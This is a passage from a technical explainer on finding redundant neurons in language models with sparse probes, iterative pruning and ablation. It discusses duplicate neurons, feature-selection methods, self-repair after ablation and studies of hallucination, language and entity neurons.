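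Cavus and colleagues measured this for their hallucination probes on Gemma 3 4B, using five resamples per dataset. The average similarity was 0.47 for trivia questions (TriviaQA), 0.69 for biomedical questions (BioASQ) and 0.45 for web questions (NQ-Open). They treat any value below 0.7 as a warning, but acknowledge that this threshold is a rule of thumb. The example with A, A′ and B would also fall below it, so a low value is a reason to look for duplicates and doesn't show that the probe found nothing real.

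They also refitted the probes with an L2 penalty, which spreads weight over correlated neurons, and ranked the neurons by weight. A selection of the same size from the top of this ranking shared at most a quarter of its neurons with the original L1 selection, and none for NQ-Open. Duplicates would have this effect, because if ten copies share a weight of 1, each gets 0.1, and a weaker neuron without copies can outrank them all. But a ranking of 348,160 weights, based on at most 2,000 questions, would be unreliable even without duplicates.

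Selections can be much more stable than this. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selected units that distinguish human from machine-written text, for each of six text generators. The average similarity between runs was 0.67 to 0.76, compared with less than 0.01 for random sets of the same size. Between 45 and 62 of the 9,216 units appeared in at least 12 of 15 runs, and a probe on those units alone was 86.5–97.2% accurate. (These are coordinates of BERT's summary of the text, not MLP neurons.)

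A neuron can have a duplicate even when the probe's selection is stable. If neuron A is always slightly better than its duplicate A′, a sparse probe will select A every time, and the researcher won't find A′ without removing A first.

### Neurons that don't belong on the list

As the good neurons run out, iterative pruning starts to collect neurons for other features that merely correlate with the label. Suppose the French passages in a dataset mention farming a little more often than the others do. A neuron for farming might have δ = 0.5 and an accuracy of 60%. After pruning removes the neurons for French, the farming neuron could be the best one left, and we couldn't tell it from a weak neuron for French by its score.

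This can happen in the first round too. In the worked example, the sparse probe selected B because its noise was independent of A's, but a neuron for an unrelated topic is likely to have that property. If B were the farming neuron, the probe would have selected a neuron that only correlates with French and rejected a second neuron for French.

Gurnee and colleagues write that iterative pruning would "enumerate all important neurons", but strictly speaking it lists predictive ones. To remove neurons that only track something correlated with the feature, a researcher can look at what activates each neuron in ordinary text, add examples of the suspected confounder to the negative class, and repeat the procedure. If the dataset contains plenty of farming passages in other languages, the farming neuron's score should fall to near chance.

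Neurons that are redundant on the probing dataset may not be redundant on other text. On the dataset, a single neuron can identify a compound word such as "social security" almost perfectly, so the others add little. But on wider text each neuron also fires on unrelated phrases, and a probe has to add several neurons' activations together to detect "social security" reliably.

Before calling two neurons duplicates, a researcher should also compare their activations on a broad sample of text. More varied negative examples reduce the redundancy that comes only from the choice of dataset. Any sample will leave out some kinds of text, so it's better to say that neurons are redundant for a label on a named dataset.

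The hallucination probes suggest that the selected neurons can change a lot with the dataset. In Gemma 3 4B, the selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet a probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ, higher than its 0.702 on NQ-Open. This is close to an iterative pruning test, since the probe did well on BioASQ without the neurons selected for BioASQ. The comparison isn't exact, because the transfer scores came from separate runs whose selections may have differed slightly.

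### Adaptive thresholding and network pruning

To find out what can replace the neurons that a probe selected, iterative pruning removes them. It is easy to confuse with adaptive thresholding, which shrinks a single probe by removing the neurons with the smallest weights. Gurnee and colleagues used adaptive thresholding to sweep over values of k.

A list of the neurons that adaptive thresholding drops wouldn't be a list of duplicates either. If we fit a probe to A, A′ and B with no penalty on the weights, each copy gets a weight proportional to δ / (1 + ρ) = 3/1.95 = 1.54, and B gets 1. Pruning from three neurons to two therefore drops B and keeps both copies. With ten copies, each gets only 0.31, and the procedure drops seven of them before it drops B. Which neurons survive depends on how many copies there were at the start.

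Engineers also call it "pruning" when they delete parts of a network to make it smaller. They look for neurons the network can do without, and often train the remaining ones further to make up for the loss. For example, in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) find pairs of very similar neurons in small networks that draw images, delete one of each pair at random, retrain, and repeat.

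Pruning methods discard the neurons that someone studying redundancy would want to record. Retraining also makes the result harder to interpret. If a network recovers after losing a neuron, another neuron may already have had the same function, or may have learned it during retraining.

### Finding the best set or every relevant neuron

Statisticians studied this problem long before anyone applied sparse probes to language models. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes two goals. The minimal-optimal problem is to find the smallest set of variables that predicts the label as well as the full set does. The all-relevant problem is to find every variable that carries information about the label, either alone or in combination with others. The paper's motivating example is gene-expression data, where a biologist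 wants to know all the genes involved in a disease, not just enough of them to diagnose it.

If A′ is an exact copy of A, a minimal-optimal set contains only one of them, while the all-relevant set contains both. If A′ is a near-copy, it would also belong in the minimal-optimal set given unlimited data, because adding it to A and B raises accuracy from 94.3% to 94.5%. But a limit on k, or the noise in a dataset of ordinary size, is enough to exclude it.

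Nilsson and colleagues prove that the all-relevant problem is much harder in general, because a variable may be informative only in combination with certain others. Iterative pruning doesn't fully solve it. Suppose the layer contains neuron A, a neuron C that cancels A's noise, and a copy of C, but no copy of A. A 2-sparse probe selects A and C in the first round, and both are pruned. The copy of C is useless without A, so no later round will find it.

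*Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2010) describes Boruta, a method that looks for the all-relevant set more directly. Boruta makes a shuffled copy of every variable and trains a random forest on the originals and the copies together. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on only part of the data. Boruta keeps the variables that are repeatedly more important than the best shuffled copy. Like the shuffled-label baseline, this tests whether a neuron carries any information, so Boruta would keep the farming neuron too.

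The elastic net, from Zou and Hastie's *Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net* (2005), keeps groups of correlated variables together by adding a squared penalty to the L1 penalty:

λ₁ Σ_j |w_j| + λ₂ Σ_j w_j²

Suppose A and A′ are exact copies and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 part of the elastic-net penalty is 1 however the probe divides the weight. The squared part is 1 if all the weight is on one copy and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 if they share it equally, so the elastic net selects both. This is called the grouping effect. Gurnee and colleagues used elastic-net penalties in adaptive thresholding, so their larger probes may have kept duplicates together, but at small k a probe has too few neurons to include duplicates.

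Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in a 2010 paper of that name, fits a sparse model to many random halves of the data and keeps the variables selected most often. This protects well against chance findings, but it undercounts duplicates, because a sparse fit tends to select only one of them. If A and A′ each appear in half of the fits and B appears in all of them, a threshold of 60% keeps B and rejects A and A′, the two best neurons. To avoid this, a researcher could first group near-duplicates and then count how often any member of a group appears.

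### Removing directions instead of neurons

The same idea works for directions, which can combine many neurons or coordinates. In iterative nullspace projection, a method from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020), the researcher fits an ordinary linear probe, removes its direction from the activations, and fits another. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, each activation vector h becomes

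h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

The process ends when no linear probe does better than chance. Researchers usually use it to erase a property from the activations, but the number of rounds also measures how redundantly a layer represents the property.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example. A layer stores a yes-or-no value y twice, so h = (y, y), and a probe happens to read the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second coordinate. Someone who removed the direction and then tested the model would wrongly conclude that the layer no longer contained y.

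Real networks behave in much the same way. Jiang trained small models of five types on three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones, combining a series of permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 cases.

Erasing the information took many more rounds. The layers had 128 dimensions. For parity (odd or even), the fastest type of model needed an average of 66 directions removed before probes fell to chance, and others were still above chance after 100, where Jiang stopped. For bracket depth, every type was still above chance at that limit, with new probes right 31–45% of the time, compared with about 9% for guessing. In larger pretrained models, probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases after the removal of up to 256 of 768 directions.

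The number of rounds depends on the directions that the probes happen to find as well as on the model, so these numbers don't mean that a layer holds 66 copies of one bit. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear probes trained with the usual smooth losses can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every class. For a yes-or-no property, removing one direction is therefore enough, provided it's the right one. In Jiang's example, the class averages differ along (1, 1), and removing that direction leaves nothing for a probe to find, whereas a probe that starts with the first coordinate needs two rounds.

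Iterative pruning has to remove each neuron whole, along with everything else it represents. Nullspace projection may remove a small part of hundreds of neurons without identifying any of them, so the results of the two methods can't be compared directly.

Jiang's control experiments are useful for neurons as well. Removing many directions can do damage regardless of which ones are removed, so Jiang also removed random sets of the same size. On the bracket task, removing 100 random directions reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by 31–64%. The contrast was much clearer on the other two tasks, where removing the probes' directions reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten cases and removing random sets reduced it by at most 4%. Removing only the first direction had reduced it by less than 5%, which understated how much the models relied on this information.

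One model was an exception. Removing 23 directions reduced probes on the layer to chance, but the model still did its task as well as before. So probes can easily read a property from many directions in a layer even when the model doesn't need the property there.

### How much redundancy there is in language models

*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) gives an early and often cited estimate. They classified 85% of neurons across the network as redundant in the language models BERT and XLNet. For a particular task, they could remove at least 92%. Their method kept 97% of the original performance using at most 10% of the neurons.

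Recent attempts to shrink models give lower figures. *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks* (2026) deletes about 40% of the removable units in BERT and still reports competitive results on several language tasks. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam and Tausif-Ul-Islam, 2026) could remove about 15–20% of neurons from models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters specialised for mathematics or code before accuracy dropped sharply and the models produced faulty text more often. Further training recovered much of the loss.

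These percentages aren't comparable, because a classifier that reads a model's activations can work with far fewer neurons than a model that must still generate text. They are also weak evidence about any one feature. A model that can lose 15% of its neurons may still have only one neuron for French, and some of the neurons removed may be used for rare tasks that the tests didn't cover.

The correlations above 0.7 that Cavus and colleagues found for 19 of their 22 hallucination neurons are closer to what a user of sparse probes needs to know. Read alone, this figure could exaggerate the redundancy, because two neurons that respond to the same label are correlated even if their noise is independent. When the classes are equally common,

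overall correlation = (ρ + δ²/4) / (1 + δ²/4)

For δ = 3 and ρ = 0, this gives 0.69. Two such neurons nearly meet the threshold, even though using both instead of one raises accuracy from 93.3% to 98.3%.

The shared label is unlikely to explain the correlations in Gemma, though. The probe on BioASQ had an AUC of 0.974, which corresponds to a δ of about 2.75 if the scores follow normal curves. Even if every neuron were as good as that whole probe, the label would produce a correlation of only about 0.65. On NQ-Open, where the AUC was 0.628, it would produce about 0.05. Most of the selected neurons therefore seem to have near-duplicates. Calculating the correlations separately within each class would show whether they do, and iterative pruning would show how many rounds of replacements there are.

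Shilov and colleagues look for groups of cooperating neurons without a probe or labels, which avoids the bias toward small sets. For ten million prompts, they estimated how much each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B influenced the predicted next word, and kept the top five neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together far more often than expected from their individual frequencies, and divided the network of links into groups. Copies can end up in the same group because the method scores each neuron by its own influence.

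The groups account for only part of the model's behaviour. On 10.3% of new prompts, at least one group of up to 128 neurons passed the researchers' tests for being necessary and sufficient for at least one layer's contribution. Groups made by shuffling neurons passed on 3%. The method can also put neurons that work together in different groups, because each run assigns a neuron to only one group.

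Redundancy varied widely within the groups. Removing any one of the six neurons that promote a vowel after "an" had almost no effect. Removing the neurons in layers 5 and 14 together raised the divergence between the pruned and normal models' predictions from 0.06 to 0.65, and removing a third, in layer 12, raised it to 2.20. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 could also produce most of the group's effect without the other four. But in a group that copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other neurons in that group could not replace it.

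## Testing by ablation whether the recovered neurons matter

Iterative pruning produces a list of neurons that predict a label, such as whether a text is in French. The model may use some of these neurons to process French. Others may track a correlate such as farming, or carry information about French that no later layer uses. A probe can't distinguish these cases because it only reads activations. To find out which neurons matter, a researcher has to ablate them by fixing their activations at a constant value, then measure how the model's output changes.

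### Why removing one neuron can mislead

Suppose neurons A and A′ both fire on French, and a unit in a later layer fires when at least one of them is active. Ablating either neuron alone changes nothing, because the other still activates the later unit, but ablating both removes the feature. Someone who tested the neurons one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement an OR gate. It also describes ADDER gates, where the later unit sums its inputs, and AND gates, where it needs all of them. The table shows how much of the feature disappears in each case if A and A′ contribute equally.

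| Gate | A ablated | A′ ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| ADDER | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| AND | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If ablating the neurons together causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from ablating each one alone, the neurons can substitute for each other. If the loss is smaller than that sum, they depend on each other.

The gates also explain how a set of neurons can pass Arora and colleagues' faithfulness test, by reproducing the behaviour on its own, yet fail their completeness test, because ablating the set doesn't remove the behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proves that faithfulness needs only one input from each OR gate, but completeness needs every input. A sparse probe that selects A and skips A′ may therefore return a set that is faithful but incomplete.

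### Setting up the test

A researcher can first ablate each recovered neuron separately, then cumulatively in the order that iterative pruning found them: A, then A and A′, then A, A′ and B. She should continue even if the first steps have no effect, because if ten neurons feed an OR gate, the first nine cumulative ablations do nothing.

However, the size of each step doesn't measure that neuron's importance. In an OR gate with two inputs, the whole loss appears when the second neuron is ablated, whichever one that is. Ablating all the neurons except one avoids this problem because it shows whether the remaining neuron is enough by itself.

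The effect of ablating the recovered neurons also needs to be compared with the effect of ablating random groups of the same size from the same layers. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) zeroed neurons it had linked to grammar and used five random groups as controls. Removing random attention and MLP units lowered accuracy by less than 1%, but removing random coordinates of the layers' outputs did more damage in late layers. A control group from other layers could therefore make the recovered neurons look more or less important than they are.

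Five random groups are enough to reveal a large difference but not a small one. If the recovered neurons were no different from a random group, ablating them would still do the most damage of the six in one run out of six. With 99 random groups, that chance is 1%. Choosing control neurons that are active about as often as the recovered ones also helps, since ablating neurons that rarely fire has little effect.

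Loss is more sensitive than accuracy. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right word from 0.90 to 0.60, the word is still the model's top choice, so accuracy doesn't change. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Many studies report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token.

The result also depends on the value at which the researcher fixes the neuron. Setting it to zero is reasonable if its activation is normally near zero, but otherwise this also removes a constant that later layers may depend on. Fixing the baseball neuron in Pythia 2.8B at zero raised the loss more than three times as much as fixing it at its average. Mean ablation avoids this problem, provided the mean comes from suitable text. If a French neuron averages 2 on French text and 0.1 on other text, fixing it at 0.1 removes the French signal, but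 fixing it at 2 leaves the signal in place.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) ablates neurons by setting each one to its mean activation on the opposite language. In Llama-3-8B, doing this to neurons specific to Hindi in its native script multiplied the perplexity of Hindi text by 7.74, a rise in loss of about 2.05 per token. In Gemma-2-2B, however, zeroing neurons associated with word order did less damage in several languages than random ablations did, and perplexity sometimes fell.

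Finally, the researcher should measure the ablation's effect on text unrelated to the feature. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disrupting a few critical neurons can cause failures across several abilities at once. So if an ablation raises the loss on French, English and Python alike, it isn't evidence that the neurons are specific to French.

A comparison with random neurons doesn't remove this concern. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled 5,228 neurons associated with grammar, 1.1% of the neurons in a 32-layer model. The next word changed grammatical category 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% when the same number of random neurons were disabled in each layer. The grammar neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but a model with widespread damage would also produce words of the wrong category.

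Researchers can distinguish specific from general damage by matching control ablations on the harm they do instead of the number of neurons they remove. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) recommends comparing ablations that reduce overall language performance equally, and varying how much of the model they remove. To test a group of French neurons, a researcher could enlarge the random control group until ablating it reduces performance on English as much as ablating the French group does, then compare the losses on French.

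### The French neuron and the factual neurons

Gurnee and colleagues tested neurons for French by fixing one at zero on every token. This raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in Pythia 70M, but by only 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B. The loss on other text barely changed, which is good evidence that the neurons do something specific to French.

The effect was 40 times smaller in the larger model, which has about 43 times as many neurons. The larger model may spread the same work over more neurons, in which case ablating a group of French neurons should have a much larger effect. But two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and the larger one may have other ways to recognise French, such as through attention. If its normal loss were 2 per token, a rise of 0.2% would be 0.004, which would be very hard to detect by measuring accuracy.

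By contrast, when the model classified people after seeing a few solved examples, deleting a single neuron for gender, occupation or whether the person was alive hardly affected its answers. The team suggests that either earlier layers had already computed the fact or other neurons made up for the missing one.

Ablating the whole recovered group would help distinguish the explanations. If the neurons are redundant copies, the model should answer incorrectly once all of them are ablated. If earlier layers have already written the fact into the residual stream, later layers can read it there, and ablating the group should have little effect. A null result would still be ambiguous, because the group might not include every copy.

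A more direct test is to ablate part of the neuron's input. If a linear probe can read a person's occupation from the residual stream just before the neuron's layer, the researcher can remove that information from the neuron's input only. If the neuron then stops firing, it was responding to a fact that earlier layers had computed. If it keeps firing for the right people, it must compute at least part of the fact from something else, such as the name.

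She can then ablate the earlier neurons that write the fact. If the later neuron stops responding and the model also gets the answer wrong, the earlier neurons are the better place to intervene. Both explanations could still be true, since several later neurons may respond redundantly to the same fact after the earlier neurons have written it.

### When later layers compensate

A third possible explanation is that the rest of the model changed its behaviour in response to the ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind, as reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They named the effect after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

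The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance, both based on the logit of the model's most likely next token, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The direct effect is what the layer's output contributes to that logit with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the researchers replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond.

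The researchers ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts, a method called resample ablation. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the layer's direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation also deprives later layers of information. Later layers compensated in two ways. In some cases another attention layer increased its contribution, as layer 20 did after layer 18 was ablated. Late MLP layers, which normally push the top token's logit down, also pushed it down less.

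In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, they explained 92% of the variance in how later layers' direct effects changed. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training so that a network learns to work without them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. They define

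self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction.

Part of this compensation requires no response from any other neuron or head. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, which amplifies everything that remains. If S′ is the factor after the ablation,

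change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they consider the figure rough. They advise researchers to avoid zero ablation, which changes the stream's size most, or to hold S at its normal value.

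Other compensation comes from neurons that normally counteract the ablated head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the 0.7 as self-repair, but the head's net contribution really was 0.3, so a small ablation effect isn't always an underestimate.

Such opposition also occurs in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, most strongly in the first two thirds of the layers. The correction also adjusts to the strength of the previous layer's output, so weakening a layer should weaken the correction that follows.

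Self-repair differs from the redundancy that iterative pruning looks for. A redundant neuron already carries the information when the model runs normally, whereas a unit that takes over after an ablation may do nothing beforehand. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output y = x + f, where x normally equals some signal u. The unit f stays at 0 while x is intact and becomes u when x is missing. A probe on normal activations could never find f, because f is always 0 in them.

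A researcher can look for such backups by recording the other neurons' activations before and after the ablation. If A′ was already active and its activation doesn't change, it was a redundant copy. If another neuron becomes active only after A is ablated, the model has repaired itself. Repeating iterative pruning on activations from the ablated model could find these neurons, though they may differ between prompts. When Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M, they found that no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

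Both studies of self-repair ablated attention heads or whole layers. It is less clear how much a model compensates for losing a few MLP neurons, because the disturbance is usually much smaller. Compensation was usually incomplete in both studies, so ablating an important component should still have some measurable effect.

### Neurons for a single person or place

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* that changing one neuron can make Qwen2.5-7B forget a person. They call these neurons entity cells. The result is surprising given how much scope there is for redundancy and repair.

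They didn't use a probe. For each of 200 well-known people, places and works, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and looked for a neuron with consistently high activation at the end of the name. With z as a neuron's activation after standardising it on unrelated prompts, the score was

stability = (mean of z)² / standard deviation of z

The top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the names. The team then multiplied its activation by numbers from 1 down to −3. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 lowered the score for recalling facts about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed the team's test for an effect specific to the name.

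The team interprets this as evidence that the neurons are necessary, but multiplying by −3 is a stronger intervention than ablation. Suppose ten neurons each contribute 1 towards recognising Obama, and later layers need a total of at least 7. Setting one neuron to zero leaves 9, and the model still recognises him. Multiplying it by −3 leaves 9 − 3 = 6, and recognition fails. The experiment shows that changing one neuron can block access to the facts, but this could happen even if the neuron were redundant.

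A second experiment tested whether a name's neurons could supply the name when it was missing from a question. The team replaced the name with "X", gave X the average internal representation of the 200 names, and activated one or more of the name's neurons. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time. With another name's neurons, or only the average representation, the figure was 1.8%. The team chose the activation strength separately for each name, which they acknowledge makes the result optimistic.

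The neurons may also be less specific than the Obama example suggests. The team's list gives one neuron for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Troy and Helen of Troy. Suppressing one of these neurons might affect both names, and a comparison with an unrelated name wouldn't reveal this.

The evidence is weaker in the six other models. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was the same for 190 of the 200 names, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test. Qwen3-8B gave mixed results. The table compares the original model with the four from other families.

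| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Names that also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also affected the control name, so the forgetting was less selective. Other models may represent names with groups of neurons, which a search for the single most stable neuron could miss.

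These results needn't conflict with the failed ablations of factual neurons in Pythia. Early-layer neurons that identify a person could be a bottleneck, while later neurons for gender or occupation might only respond to facts the model has already retrieved. But the two studies used different models and interventions, so testing this explanation would require applying the same ablation to both kinds of neuron in one model.

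### Ablating whole groups

Recent studies that ablate groups of neurons find specific but often small effects. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that distinguish between two meanings of a word, such as "match" or "light". In models of up to 345 million parameters, mean ablation of about 50 of these neurons changed predictions three to five times as much as ablating matched groups. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The absolute changes were tiny, with a KL divergence of 0.001 or less. As with the French neurons, a group of fixed size seems to matter less in a larger model.

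The researchers also measured how ablation affected sentences using the meaning they hadn't targeted. For 53 words in GPT-2, ablating the neurons for one meaning across all layers raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating neurons that didn't distinguish the meanings had little effect on either set. This comparison is more informative than the total change in predictions, because general damage to the model would have raised perplexity on both sets.

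Cavus and colleagues directly tested a group of neurons that a sparse probe had selected, the hallucination neurons. Suppressing them together shifted accuracy significantly more than suppressing random neurons, and the result held with 500 evaluation questions and five random seeds. This supports the claim by Gao and colleagues that the selected neurons influence the model's answers, but the probe left out other neurons that correlated closely with most of them.

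Ablating those correlates would show whether they matter too. If suppressing them instead of the selected neurons changes accuracy by a similar amount, the probe selected only one of several groups with this influence. Suppressing both groups together would then show whether they can substitute for each other, as A and A′ do in the OR gate, or whether their effects add up.
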